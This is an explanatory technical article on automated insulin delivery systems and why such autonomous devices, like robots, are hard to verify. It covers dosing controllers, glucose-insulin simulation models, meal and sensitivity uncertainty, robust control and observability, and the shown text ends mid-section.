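# Autonomous insulin devices and robots: why they are hard to verify and why users stop checking them

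## How an automatic insulin device works

An automated insulin delivery (AID) system, or artificial pancreas, measures glucose in the body and doses insulin in response. It connects a glucose sensor, a dosing algorithm and an insulin pump in one control loop. Most users have type 1 diabetes, but some have type 2. About 1.5 million of the 11 million people on intensive insulin treatment in Europe and the United States have such a system, according to *Data Published in Journal of Diabetes Science and Technology from First-in-Human Study* (2026), a press release from the Swiss pump developer PharmaSens.

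Between meals, the device sets the dose by itself every few minutes, day and night. That makes it an autonomous cyber-physical system, a machine whose software reads sensors and acts on the physical world without a human approving each action. Warehouse robots and self-driving cars fit the same definition. James, Palmer and colleagues (2026) class AID systems as safety-critical cyber-physical technologies in *Artificial Pancreas Implantables*. They are safety-critical because a software error can give users the wrong dose of a drug they cannot live without.

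### Why too much and too little insulin both do harm

Insulin is the hormone that lets muscle and fat take up glucose from the blood and keeps the liver from releasing more. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the pancreatic cells that make insulin, so the person needs to take insulin every day for life.

An insulin overdose does its harm within hours. Glucose falls below 70 mg/dL, the threshold for hypoglycemia, and if it keeps falling, the brain runs short of fuel, which can cause seizures and loss of consciousness. Underdosing usually does harm more slowly. Glucose above 180 mg/dL counts as hyperglycemia, and long periods of it damage the nerves, eyes and kidneys. When insulin is almost absent, however, the body burns fat instead of glucose, and acidic by-products called ketones build up in the blood. This condition, diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), can be fatal. Pump users are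 at risk because a pump delivers only rapid-acting insulin, in small amounts. If the tube kinks or the reservoir runs dry, they have no long-acting reserve under the skin, and DKA can develop within hours.

The device can add insulin but cannot remove it. A few systems also carry glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, but nearly all carry only insulin. After an overdose, these devices can only stop the pump and sound an alarm, so the user has to eat sugar.

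### One turn of the loop

The cycle starts with a continuous glucose monitor (CGM). Its sensor estimates glucose every few minutes from the fluid between cells rather than from blood, so each reading is slightly delayed and has some error. *New closed-loop insulin systems* (Boughton and Hovorka, 2021) describes the usual layout, in which the sensor sends its readings to an algorithm on a smartphone or on the pump.

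The algorithm then estimates the current glucose level, how fast it is changing, and the insulin on board, which is the insulin already delivered that has not yet acted. No sensor measures insulin on board, so the software calculates it from the pump's record of past doses and an assumed curve for how quickly the body uses insulin. Under the simplest assumption, a straight-line decline over four hours, a dose of 6 units leaves 4.5 units on board after one hour and 3 units after two.

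The device then calculates the dose. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues, 2026) reports that current systems commonly adjust delivery every five minutes, that most predict glucose 30 to 60 minutes ahead, and that they aim for targets between 87 and 180 mg/dL. Many algorithms have safety modules that put hard limits on this calculation. According to the review *Coming of age*, these modules cap the insulin on board or the delivery rate, or suspend delivery when glucose is low or falling.

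The pump carries out the decision by pushing a tiny amount of insulin through a thin tube into the tissue under the skin. For someone who needs 24 units of background insulin a day, each five-minute portion is about 0.08 units.

Insulin under the skin begins to act after around 20 minutes and peaks between one and three hours after the dose, according to *Continuous Intraperitoneal Insulin Infusion for People With Type 1 Diabetes* (Oliver, Gehr and colleagues, 2026). At one decision every five minutes, the algorithm makes four more dosing decisions before its first dose has any effect, and between 12 and 36 more before that dose peaks. It tracks insulin on board because a controller that used glucose alone would respond to a high reading by adding insulin, then get the same high reading and add more.

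### How the algorithm chooses a dose

Commercial systems draw on three families of controller: proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, model predictive control (MPC) and fuzzy logic.

PID control is the oldest of these in general engineering and the easiest to write down. Let *e* be the error, meaning measured glucose minus the target. The insulin rate *u* is then

$$u(t) = u_b + K_P\,e(t) + K_I \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_D\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

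where *u_b* is a baseline rate and the three constants *K* set how strongly the controller reacts. The proportional term responds to how far glucose is from target now, the integral term to how far and how long it has been off target, and the derivative term to how fast it is moving. Ritschel, Reenberg and colleagues (2022), in *A one-size-fits-all artificial pancreas for people with type 1 diabetes*, publish a full set of constants for a controller of this type, which they tested on simulated patients. Suppose that, long after the last meal, glucose reads 144 mg/dL against their target of 108, and has risen by 3.6 mg/dL in five minutes. Their proportional term adds 0.6 thousandths of a unit per minute and their derivative term 0.4. For the person on 24 units a day, that raises the background rate by about 6 per cent. Their integral term adjusts the baseline itself, and very unevenly: a single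 reading of 61 mg/dL lowers it by as much as 25 readings of 180 mg/dL raise it. Below 54 mg/dL the controller shuts off background insulin altogether. The weakness of PID lies in its timing. It reacts only once glucose has already moved, as *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* points out, and after a meal that is late. Galeano and colleagues list Medtronic's MiniMed 780G as a PID system.

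Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the body to choose doses. At each reading, the software predicts glucose under many possible insulin schedules, gives each schedule a penalty score, and picks the one with the lowest score. It delivers only the first step of that schedule, then starts over at the next reading. Because the model includes absorption, the predictions account for insulin already under the skin. Designers set the penalty to be highest for the outcomes they most want to avoid. Ritschel and colleagues used one such penalty offline, to study ideal meal doses, and gave low glucose a weight of one million. Under their formula, the penalty for a predicted glucose of 68 mg/dL, just under the limit of 70, is more than 3,000 times the penalty for 144. If the model describes someone's body poorly, the controller will pick poor doses. Ritschel and colleagues chose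 a model-free design because fitting a good model to each user remains difficult. MPC is nonetheless the most widespread type, and Galeano and colleagues place CamAPS FX, Omnipod 5, DBLG1 and Control-IQ in this family.

Fuzzy logic replaces the equations with rules taken from experienced clinicians. One rule might be that if glucose is high and rising and little insulin from earlier doses is still active, delivery should increase a lot. The logic is "fuzzy" because its categories overlap. A reading of 170 mg/dL can count as 70 per cent "high" and 30 per cent "normal", and the controller blends the doses that the two matching rules prescribe. According to *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity*, researchers piloted the best-known example, MD-Logic, in 2010. Clinicians can read and dispute the rules, but the combined effect of several dozen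 is harder to foresee.

Commercial products do not fit these labels neatly, because manufacturers add safety modules and combine methods from more than one family. They also keep the details of their algorithms secret, so an outside engineer who wants to check a controller often does not have its formula.

### The reference case: a 60-gram meal

Background insulin meets only part of the day's need, so meals require a larger dose at once, called a bolus. Two personal numbers determine its size. The insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and the insulin sensitivity factor is how much one unit lowers glucose. The calculations from here on use an imaginary adult for whom one unit covers 10 g of carbohydrate and lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL. Each gram of carbohydrate eaten without insulin therefore raises this person's glucose by 5 mg/dL.

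Ritschel and colleagues treat 60 g of carbohydrate as a medium meal for someone who weighs 70 kg. The dose for it is

60 g ÷ 10 g per unit = 6 units.

If glucose is off target before the meal, or earlier insulin is still working, the calculation gets two more terms:

dose = carbohydrate ÷ 10 + (glucose − target) ÷ 50 − insulin on board.

Suppose the target is 110 mg/dL, the reading is 210, and 1.5 units of earlier insulin are still active. The dose is 6 units for the meal plus 2 to correct the high reading, minus the 1.5 still active, which comes to 6.5 units. If the device ignored the active insulin, it would give 8 units, which is 1.5 too many. Each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, so the person would end up 75 mg/dL below target, at 35, well within the range where people lose consciousness.

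Eating without the meal dose is dangerous, and so is taking the dose without eating. Eating 60 g of carbohydrate with no insulin would raise glucose from 110 to 410 mg/dL. Taking 6 units and then not eating would lower it by 300 mg/dL, which is more than the starting level of 110. In practice, the liver releases some glucose and the straight-line rule stops being accurate before that point, but the person would still need sugar quickly.

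Making the dose proportional to carbohydrate is also a convention. When Ritschel and colleagues computed ideal doses for simulated patients, the relationship was not a straight line, and their controller halves the insulin per gram beyond 0.5 g of carbohydrate per kilogram of body weight, or 35 g for a 70 kg adult. If the first 35 g took one unit per 10 g, as in the reference case, the same 60 g meal would get 4.75 units instead of 6. That difference would change blood glucose by about 60 mg/dL, solely because of the choice of rule, even with every input correct.

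### Who announces the meal

A hybrid closed loop adjusts background insulin by itself but needs the user to announce meals, which a fully closed loop doesn't require. The systems on sale for type 1 diabetes are hybrid, and Galeano and colleagues note that all of them require the user to enter carbohydrates except the iLet, which starts from body weight and takes a rough description of the meal's size.

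Automatic insulin devices ask users to announce meals mainly because insulin is absorbed slowly. Suppose the reference adult eats 60 g of carbohydrate without announcing it and digests it evenly over two hours. Glucose then rises by 2.5 mg/dL a minute. If the algorithm needs 15 minutes of readings to recognise the meal, and the insulin takes another 20 minutes to begin acting, glucose rises by almost 90 mg/dL in the meantime. Someone who started at 110 mg/dL is then near 200 and still rising. A larger late dose would bring the peak down sooner, but much of that insulin would still be active after the meal had been absorbed. Announcing the meal lets the device start delivering insulin before glucose rises.

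Manufacturers are nonetheless working to eliminate meal announcements. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, discusses a first-in-human trial of the MiniMed Vivera algorithm in 24 adults with type 1 diabetes, with three phases of three weeks each. The results suggest that the algorithm may hold glucose targets without meal announcements, but a trial this small and short justifies little more than a larger trial. Insulet, which makes the Omnipod pumps, is enrolling up to 350 adults in a trial of a fully closed loop for type 2 diabetes and plans a US launch in 2028. People with type 2 diabetes often still make some insulin, so success in that trial would not show that a fully closed loop works for type 1.

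### Worn and implanted devices

Most AID systems are worn outside the body. The sensor is a patch with a fine filament that sits under the skin, and the pump clips to a belt or sticks to the body. When something seems wrong, the user can peel off the patch, check for a bent tube and fit a new one at home. Implanted parts are uncommon, and as of 2026 implanted sensors are much further along in development than implanted pumps.

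The implanted sensor in use, the Eversense 365, stays under the skin for a year. Its maker, Senseonics (2026), announced in January that the first patients had received it with an AID system called twiist, and Sequel Med Tech and Senseonics (2026) announced availability across the United States in February. By November it also worked with the iLet, according to Gonzales (2026) in *Eversense 365 Now Works With iLet*. Few people were using it for automated dosing at mid-year. Senseonics' *Real-World Evidence of Eversense 365 Presented at ADA* (2026) covers 12,360 sensors whose wearers decided on doses themselves and only 153 people whose sensor fed an AID system. The Eversense 365 needs a transmitter on the skin above it, but its planned successor, Freedom, does not. Freedom entered its first human trial in October, according to Pennic (2026) in *Senseonics Doses First Human in Trial of Freedom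 Fully Implantable One-Year CGM*.

An implanted pump changes the loop more deeply because it delivers insulin into the peritoneal cavity, the space around the abdominal organs. Surgeons place the pump in the abdominal wall, with a catheter that leads into the cavity. Insulin drains from there towards the liver, much as it does from a healthy pancreas. Oliver and colleagues report that it reaches the vein to the liver within one minute and peaks after 15 minutes. In the unannounced meal above, glucose would rise by about 40 mg/dL before any insulin arrives, instead of almost 90. A small pilot supports this estimate. Ten adults spent 24 hours on a fully closed loop by each route and ate three unannounced meals of 70, 40 and 70 g. Delivery into the abdomen gave significantly more time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, with no difference in exposure to hypoglycemia.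 However, Oliver and colleagues know of no randomised trial that has compared this route with a modern hybrid loop that delivers insulin under the skin.

Faster insulin makes the controller's task easier because fewer doses are waiting to take effect at any moment, and the effect of a wrong dose appears sooner. But the pump and catheter are implanted, so the user can't reach or inspect them. A clinic refills the reservoir through the skin every six weeks. Catheters block at a rate of 8.1 per 100 patient-years and pumps malfunction at a rate of 4.2, so a group of 100 users can expect about a dozen such faults a year. The median time from implantation to another operation is four and a half years.

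Few people have an implanted insulin device. The certified centres are mainly in France and the Netherlands, and Roche's DiaPort, a port through the abdominal wall that connects to an external pump, has been unavailable to new users since the end of 2025. Medtronic is testing a new implanted pump in *Evaluation of an Implantable Insulin Pump for Adults with Type 1 Diabetes*, a trial planned for 40 adults whose diabetes cannot be controlled with insulin delivered under the skin. According to Veeva's copy of the trial entry, the trial excludes anyone unwilling or unable to reprogram the pump from glucose readings, which suggests that patients, rather than software, adjust the insulin in this trial. Portal Diabetes (2026) wants to build an implanted pump for a fully closed loop and has received a breakthrough designation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which speeds up its dealings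 with the agency. The company expects to begin trials of the pump with its own insulin around the end of 2027. No closed-loop system with both the sensor and the pump inside the body appears to be on sale.

### The same loop in a robot

A delivery robot on a pavement works through the same cycle, using cameras and laser rangefinders instead of a glucose sensor. Its software estimates the robot's position and speed and where the people around it are heading, a planner chooses the next movement, and motors carry it out. A child who runs across the robot's path is a disturbance, as an unannounced meal is for an insulin device. A disturbance is an influence on the controlled body or machine that the controller does not choose.

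A robot that brakes comes to rest almost at once, and standing still is usually safe. An insulin pump has no comparable safe state, because insulin already in the body keeps lowering glucose for hours after the pump stops, and if the pump stays off, the user gradually moves towards diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA).

Insulin devices and robots are both hard to verify, meaning hard to prove or test against a stated requirement, for the same three reasons. Bodies and streets behave partly at random, so the same action can turn out well one day and badly the next. Sensors measure only part of the state that matters, so software can handle its data correctly and still choose the wrong dose or turn. Users also stop checking a device once they trust it, even though its remaining errors by then are the rare ones that only a person would catch.

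## Random disturbances in the body and daily life

An automatic insulin device has to handle disturbances from meals, exercise and changes in the body itself. Researchers have measured several of these disturbances in people with type 1 diabetes. For others, simulation studies assume a range.

### Meals and counting errors

Roversi, Vettoretti and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Carbohydrate Counting Error in Type 1 Diabetes Management*, compared the carbohydrate estimates in 50 adults' food diaries, covering 692 meals, with a dietitian's figures. Dinners averaged 81 g of carbohydrate, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 38 g. For the reference adult, who needs one unit of insulin per 10 g, a 38 g difference changes the dose by 3.8 units. Meal timing also varies. *Meal timing, meal frequency, and breakfast skipping in adult individuals*, a Finnish study of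 1,007 adults with type 1 diabetes, found a median of six meals a day, and 7 per cent of participants reported eating nothing between five and ten in the morning.

People also miscount what they eat. The adults in the diaries underestimated about 63 per cent of their meals, and large meals most of all. The straight line that best fits their errors is

error = 10.5 − 0.28 × carbohydrate,

with both in grams, so a typical 100 g meal goes into the device as about 83 g. For meals of 40 to 60 g the average error was close to zero, but the standard deviation was 12 g and the largest overestimate was 70 g. The 19 people in *Carbohydrate Estimation by a Mobile Phone-Based System Versus Self-Estimations of Individuals* did worse, with an average error of 28 g in either direction and outliers up to 200 g. Such results are hard to compare because, as *Assessing Carbohydrate Counting Accuracy* points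 out, the field has no standard measure of accuracy, and even the "true" content of a meal is an expert's estimate.

Suppose the reference adult eats 60 g and, with the right dose, would settle at 130 mg/dL. The user enters 75 g by mistake. The device gives 7.5 units instead of 6, and the extra insulin lowers glucose by

1.5 units × 50 mg/dL per unit = 75 mg/dL.

Glucose settles near 55 instead of 130. If counting errors followed a bell curve with the spread that Roversi and colleagues found, users would overcount about one in ten meals of this size by 15 g or more.

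A closed loop can offset part of the mistake by cutting background insulin. Someone on 24 units of background insulin a day gets one unit an hour, so the pump would have to stop for 90 minutes to withhold 1.5 units, and the reduction would take effect only later. But the straight-line rule probably overstates the harm. It predicts a difference of 50 mg/dL for a 10 g error, while *Nutrition education to type 1 diabetes patients* cites a study in which errors of 10 g made no significant difference after meals. In another study it cites, errors of 20 g worsened control.

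### Changes in the body

A meal's effect on blood glucose is uncertain even when its carbohydrates are counted perfectly. In *Substantial Intra-Individual Variability in Post-Prandial Time to Peak*, 30 children with type 1 diabetes ate a standardised breakfast on six days. The time from eating to peak glucose had a standard deviation of 38.9 minutes within the same child, compared with 18.5 minutes between children.

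Insulin sensitivity, the strength of the body's response to insulin, changes over the day. Many people's glucose rises before they wake, which clinicians call the dawn phenomenon. *Towards a Run-to-Run Adaptive Artificial Pancreas*, by Toffanin, Visentin and colleagues, cites a measured rise of almost 30 mg/dL between 3 and 7 a.m. *Diurnal Variation of Real-Life Insulin Sensitivity Factor Among Children and Adolescents* (Hegab, 2022) found that 93 young people needed larger correction doses in the morning than later in the day. However, *Diurnal Pattern of Insulin Action in Type 1 diabetes* (Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2013) found no significant difference in sensitivity between breakfast, lunch and dinner across its participants, and concluded that each person has their own pattern. *Overnight insulin requirements more variable than daytime, total daily* (Healio, 2016) reports that insulin needs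 varied more overnight than in the daytime among 32 adults who used a closed loop for 1,918 nights.

Insulin needs also change over the years. In children and adolescents on closed-loop treatment, they more than doubled in the first 48 months after diagnosis, according to *Trends in total daily dose and variability of insulin requirements*. Differences between people are larger. A widely used set of 100 simulated adults, which its developers matched to real patients, includes some who need one unit for 7.2 g of carbohydrate and others who need one for 29.5 g. A meal with 60 g of carbohydrate requires 8.3 units in the first case and 2 in the second.

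Exercise lets muscle take up glucose with less insulin, so a dose that is right at rest is too large for a run. Infections usually have the opposite effect, because stress hormones make the body resist insulin, often for days. The speed at which insulin leaves the tissue under the skin also varies. *Unannounced Meals in the Artificial Pancreas* assumes in its simulation that this speed can vary by up to 30 per cent either way at each meal. *Faster insulin action is associated with improved glycaemic outcomes* reports that, among 32 adults on a closed loop, those with slower insulin action had more variable glucose.

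### Where each disturbance enters the Bergman model

Richard Bergman and colleagues published the best-known small model of glucose and insulin in 1979. It is called the minimal model and has two equations:

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -\,[S_G + X(t)]\,G(t) + S_G\,G_b + \frac{R_a(t)}{V}$$

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = -\,p_2\,X(t) + p_2\,S_I\,[I(t) - I_b]$$

The first equation describes how glucose changes from minute to minute, and the second describes the delay between insulin's arrival in the blood and its effect.

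| Symbol | Meaning | Disturbances that change it |
|---|---|---|
| *G* | glucose in the blood | all of them, through the other terms |
| *G_b* | level where glucose settles on background insulin alone | dawn phenomenon, illness |
| *R_a* | rate at which glucose from food enters the blood | meal size, meal timing, speed of digestion |
| *V* | volume through which that glucose spreads | body size |
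| *X* | current strength of insulin's effect on glucose | follows from *I* and *S_I* |
| *I* | insulin in the blood | miscounted meals, uneven absorption |
| *I_b* | insulin in the blood on background delivery alone | differences between people |
| *S_G* | speed at which glucose returns to *G_b* without extra insulin | exercise, differences between people |
| *S_I* | insulin sensitivity | time of day, exercise, illness, differences between people |
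| *p_2* | speed at which the effect follows the insulin level | differences between people |

A meal is a separate term that adds glucose. Sensitivity, by contrast, multiplies the insulin above the background level. If nothing is changing and no food is arriving, both derivatives are zero and the equations give

$$G = \frac{S_G\,G_b}{S_G + S_I\,(I - I_b)}$$

If *S_G* is 0.02 per minute, *G_b* is 120 mg/dL and the insulin term is 0.01 per minute, glucose settles at 80 mg/dL. If insulin sensitivity rises by 30 per cent, it settles at 73 mg/dL. With no insulin above background, it stays at 120 mg/dL whatever the sensitivity. The same change in sensitivity therefore does most harm when there is a lot of extra insulin in the blood, as after a meal dose.

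### What the larger models add

The minimal model starts from insulin already in the blood and glucose already leaving the gut. A simulator for insulin devices also needs the route from the pump to the blood and from the plate to the blood. The standard one is the UVA/Padova simulator, from the Universities of Virginia and Padova. In 2008 the FDA accepted it as a substitute for preclinical trials of certain insulin treatments, including closed-loop algorithms. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, describe its 2013 version. It splits glucose into an amount in the blood, *G_p*, and an amount in slower tissues such as muscle, *G_t*:

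$$\frac{dG_p}{dt} = EGP + R_a - U_{ii} - E - k_1 G_p + k_2 G_t$$

$$\frac{dG_t}{dt} = -\,U_{id} + k_1 G_p - k_2 G_t$$

*EGP* is the glucose the body makes itself, mostly in the liver, and *E* is what the kidneys remove. *U_ii* is the constant use by the brain and red blood cells, which needs no insulin, and *k_1* and *k_2* set the exchange between the two pools. *U_id* is the use that depends on insulin:

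$$U_{id} = \frac{(V_{m0} + V_{mx} X)\,G_t}{K_{m0} + G_t}, \qquad EGP = k_{p1} - k_{p2}\,G_p - k_{p3}\,X_L$$

*X_L* is insulin's delayed effect on the liver, and the remaining constants vary between virtual patients. Because *G_t* appears in both the numerator and the denominator, uptake levels off at high glucose. The 2013 version also makes insulin act more strongly when glucose is low, and adds glucagon, which raises the liver's glucose output.

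Insulin from the pump, at rate *IIR*, passes through two stores under the skin:

$$\frac{dI_{sc1}}{dt} = -(k_d + k_{a1})\,I_{sc1} + IIR, \qquad \frac{dI_{sc2}}{dt} = k_d\,I_{sc1} - k_{a2}\,I_{sc2}$$

Insulin enters the blood at a rate of *k_a1 I_sc1* + *k_a2 I_sc2*. The model represents uneven absorption by changing the three *k* constants. According to *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors*, the full model has 13 differential equations and 36 parameters for each of 300 virtual patients.

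These parameters stayed fixed for years. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* notes that the same meal gave an identical glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner, and Dalla Man and colleagues warned that results for several meals in a row would not be realistic. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) extended the model to a whole day in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* by letting insulin sensitivity vary.

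The Hovorka model, from Roman Hovorka's group in Cambridge, also has two glucose pools, *Q_1* in the blood and *Q_2* elsewhere, but gives insulin three separate effects:

$$\frac{dQ_1}{dt} = -F_{01} - F_R - x_1 Q_1 + k_{12} Q_2 + U_g + EGP_0\,(1 - x_3)$$

$$\frac{dQ_2}{dt} = x_1 Q_1 - (k_{12} + x_2)\,Q_2$$

Insulin moves glucose into the tissues (*x_1*), makes the tissues use it (*x_2*) and reduces the liver's glucose output (*x_3*). Each effect follows the insulin level *I* with its own delay and sensitivity, according to *dx_i/dt* = *k_i*(*S_i I* − *x_i*). *F_01* is glucose use that doesn't depend on insulin, *F_R* is glucose loss through the kidneys, *k_12* is the rate of glucose return from the tissues, *U_g* is glucose from the gut and *EGP_0* is the liver's glucose output without insulin.

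Later researchers added exercise to the model by multiplying the sensitivities for *x_1* and *x_2*. One of the multipliers is 1 + 2.4 × *MM*, where *MM* is the share of muscle at work. Exercise with both legs uses about a quarter of the muscle, so this multiplier is 1.6 and the same insulin has a 60 per cent stronger effect on glucose uptake. Another multiplier accounts for the intensity of the exercise.

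### Chance and ignorance

Some of this variation is unpredictable only because the device lacks data, and collecting more can fix that. The rest is random, at least given what the device can measure. Engineers call the first kind epistemic uncertainty and the second aleatory uncertainty.

The children's breakfasts show how the two differ. For a child it has never seen, a device faces both spreads at once, and they combine to √(18.5² + 38.9²), or about 43 minutes. After *n* breakfasts it has a fair estimate of this child's average, and the variance of its next prediction is

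$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right), \qquad \sigma = 38.9 \text{ minutes}$$

After 25 breakfasts, the error in the average falls to about 8 minutes, but the next breakfast still varies by almost 40 minutes. Knowing the child's average exactly would reduce the total uncertainty by only a tenth.

The line between the two kinds depends on what the device can measure. A device with data on yesterday's football or last night's sleep might be able to predict some of the variation within a child. But better information often helps less than one would hope. The best model of carbohydrate-counting errors in Roversi and colleagues' study explains 35 per cent of the variance, which narrows the typical error by only about a fifth. Its main predictor is the meal's true carbohydrate content, information the device does not have.

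### Three ways to describe variation

Designers who want to test a controller, or to build one that allows for disturbances, have to write the variation down in some form.

One option is to assume a probability distribution. *In silico design and validation of a time-varying PID controller* multiplies each virtual patient's sensitivity at each meal by a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, so about 95 per cent of values fall within 40 per cent of normal. With such a distribution, one can calculate how often glucose will go low. However, the result is only as accurate as the assumed distribution, which is least reliable at its extremes, where there are few measurements.

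A bounded set describes what could happen without assigning probabilities, and the controller must cope with everything in it. Most safety proofs take this approach. The set has to be large enough to include real dangers, but not so large that the controller becomes useless. Suppose the reference adult enters 75 g and the set allows an error of 15 g either way, so the true meal is between 60 and 90 g. A dose of 7.5 units then leaves glucose anywhere between 55 and 205 mg/dL. To keep glucose from falling below 70, the controller only has to cut the dose to 7.2 units, which raises the upper end to 220. But if the set also includes a meal that the user announces and then never eats, the largest safe dose is 1.2 units, and a user who does eat 60 g ends up at 370.

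The third option is to learn the variation from the user's own data. The algorithm in Toffanin and colleagues' study adjusts background insulin and the carbohydrate ratio once a day, using the previous day's glucose. They tested it on 100 virtual adults whose sensitivity varied randomly by up to 30 per cent. By the eighth week, time in range was 11 per cent higher than with the same controller without learning. The algorithm's learning speed is a compromise, because fast learning overreacts to one unusual day and slow learning takes weeks to help. Learned patterns also go out of date, as they would in a newly diagnosed child whose insulin needs are doubling, and they may not carry over to patients the software has never seen.

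### Robust control from survey data

*Data-Driven Robust Control for Type 1 Diabetes Under Meal and Exercise Uncertainties* (Paoletti, Liu and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to combine bounded sets with learning. The goal was a fully closed loop, in which users would not have to announce meals or exercise. The controller had to infer both from the glucose sensor and prepare for what the user was likely to do next.

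The meal data came from a 2013 US health survey in which 8,611 people reported what they ate and when. From these data, the researchers built a set that gives an interval of plausible eating rates for each time of day. A single set for everybody would have allowed almost any behaviour, so they sorted the participants into ten groups by eating pattern and used one group of 274 people, who ate a carbohydrate-rich breakfast at about nine. The survey's exercise data were too poor to use, so the researchers invented a random one-hour exercise session for each virtual patient between nine in the morning and six in the evening, and derived the intervals for muscle use and oxygen consumption from those sessions.

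A statistical test sets the ends of each interval by sorting the recorded values and discarding some from both ends. How many it discards depends on two settings, ε and α. With probability at least 1 − α, if a suitable safety condition holds everywhere in the resulting set, it also holds in reality at least a fraction 1 − ε of the time. Paoletti and colleagues set both to 0.2, which gives at least 80 per cent confidence that the condition holds at least 80 per cent of the time. With 20 recorded values of a single quantity, the interval then runs from the second smallest to the second largest, so the test discards the most extreme value at each end.

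Every few minutes, the controller looks for the insulin schedule whose worst outcome within the sets is the least bad:

$$\min_{\text{insulin}}\;\max_{u \,\in\, \mathcal{U}}\;\sum_k \gamma_k\,(G_k - 140)^2 + \beta \sum_k (\Delta \iota_k)^2$$

Here *u* is a possible course of eating and exercise, 𝒰 is the set of such courses, *G_k* is predicted glucose over the next 150 minutes, and Δι_k is the change in insulin rate from one step to the next. The weight γ_k is 2 when predicted glucose is below the target of 140 mg/dL and 1 when it is above, and β penalizes abrupt changes in the insulin rate.

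All the tests were simulations. For comparison, Paoletti and colleagues ran an ordinary predictive controller that assumed no meals or exercise. They counted 70 to 200 mg/dL as "in range", which is wider than the usual 70 to 180.

| Test (50 runs each) | In range, robust | In range, ordinary | Below 70, robust | Below 70, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One meal, as expected | 97.7% | 69.4% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
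| One meal, size and time outside the set | 84.2% | 81.5% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| One meal, an hour late | 99.0% | 67.3% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Irregular, very large meals | 87.6% | 80.6% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

On a simulated day with survey meals, the robust controller kept glucose in range more than 93 per cent of the time. During exercise, both controllers kept it in range 100 per cent of the time.

The robust controller's advantage almost disappeared when meals fell outside its set, and in two of the four meal tests it caused more hypoglycemia than the ordinary controller. The comparison also favored the robust controller, because nobody announced meals to the ordinary one, even though Paoletti and colleagues call it a hybrid closed loop. The tests therefore do not show that the robust controller would beat a real hybrid system whose user enters carbohydrates. The virtual patient also ran on the same equations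 as the controller's predictions, with fixed parameters. Meals and exercise varied but insulin sensitivity and absorption did not, so the controller was never tested on a body that its model described incorrectly.

Ortmann, Shi and colleagues (2019) worked on that gap in *Automated Insulin Delivery for Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus Patients*, building a controller that learns the daily rhythm of insulin sensitivity while it runs. With announced meals, it reduced the time below 70 mg/dL at night from 7.8 to 1.0 per cent, though only in one virtual patient over seven days. Nine years after the 2017 paper, the systems on sale for type 1 diabetes are still hybrid.

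### Why a good average can hide rare severe events

Ritschel and colleagues tested their one-size-fits-all controller on a million virtual patients for a year. Average time in range was 87.2 per cent, above the usual goal of 70, and every patient met the goal of spending less than 1 per cent of the time below 54 mg/dL. Yet the lowest sensor reading was 1.05 mmol/L, or about 19 mg/dL, low enough to cause a seizure in a real person.

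Both results are correct, because a rare event barely changes an average. One hour at 19 mg/dL lowers a person's time in range for the year by about 0.01 percentage points. Even the stricter goal of 1 per cent allows more than 87 hours a year.

Designers also can't estimate how often rare errors happen by extending a curve that fits the common ones. A bell curve fitted to the counting errors for meals of 40 to 60 g predicts an overestimate of 70 g about once in 500 million meals, but Roversi and colleagues found one among 692. For the reference adult, that mistake means seven extra units of insulin. Rare errors also add up across users. The roughly 1.5 million people with an AID system in Europe and the United States eat about 1.6 billion meals a year if they eat three a day, so an error that occurs once in a million meals would happen about 1,600 times a year.

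Severe events often occur only when several disturbances coincide. The 15 g overcount alone leaves the reference adult's glucose at 55 mg/dL. If the count is right but insulin works 10 per cent better than usual, glucose settles at a harmless 100. If both happen, the straight-line rule gives about 18. A simulation that draws the two independently will rarely combine them, but in daily life they can have the same cause. Someone who walks home from a restaurant has just eaten a meal that is hard to count, and the walk makes their muscles more sensitive to insulin.

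## What the sensors do not show

An automatic insulin device usually has one sensor, which measures glucose under the skin, but the right dose also depends on quantities this sensor cannot measure. In Bequette, Cameron and colleagues (2016), *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas*, 15 people used a fully closed loop in hotels. One person exercised at 3 p.m. on two consecutive days. Their glucose fell so far on the first day that they needed extra carbohydrate, but it barely changed on the second, although the insulin on board was similar. The two afternoons must have differed in something the software did not measure.

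### Observability and the belief state

Control engineers describe a machine or a body by its state, the quantities that, together with future inputs, determine what happens next. A system is observable if its measurements over some period, together with the known inputs, determine its state. For example, the state of a delivery robot rolling along a straight path at constant speed is its position and speed. If the robot measures its position twice, its speed can be calculated from the two readings, so the system is observable. It is not observable if the robot measures only its speed, because the readings are the same wherever it started and so can't determine its position.

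For linear systems there is an exact test. Write the state as a vector *x* with *n* entries, the inputs as *u* and the measurements as *y*:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Ax + Bu, \qquad y = Cx$$

The system is observable exactly when *n* rows of the following matrix are independent of each other:

$$\mathcal{O} = \begin{pmatrix} C \\ CA \\ \vdots \\ CA^{\,n-1} \end{pmatrix}$$

Each new block of rows represents the information added by one more derivative of the measurements. The robot's state consists of position and speed, so *n* = 2. With a position sensor, the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are independent, so both quantities can be determined. With a speed sensor, the rows are (0, 1) and (0, 0), so the position stays unknown.

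Real systems also have disturbances, and real sensors have errors. Shmarov, Bartocci and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, include both in a general form, with an artificial pancreas as one of their test cases:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x, u, d), \qquad y(t_k) = o(x(t_k)) + \eta(t_k)$$

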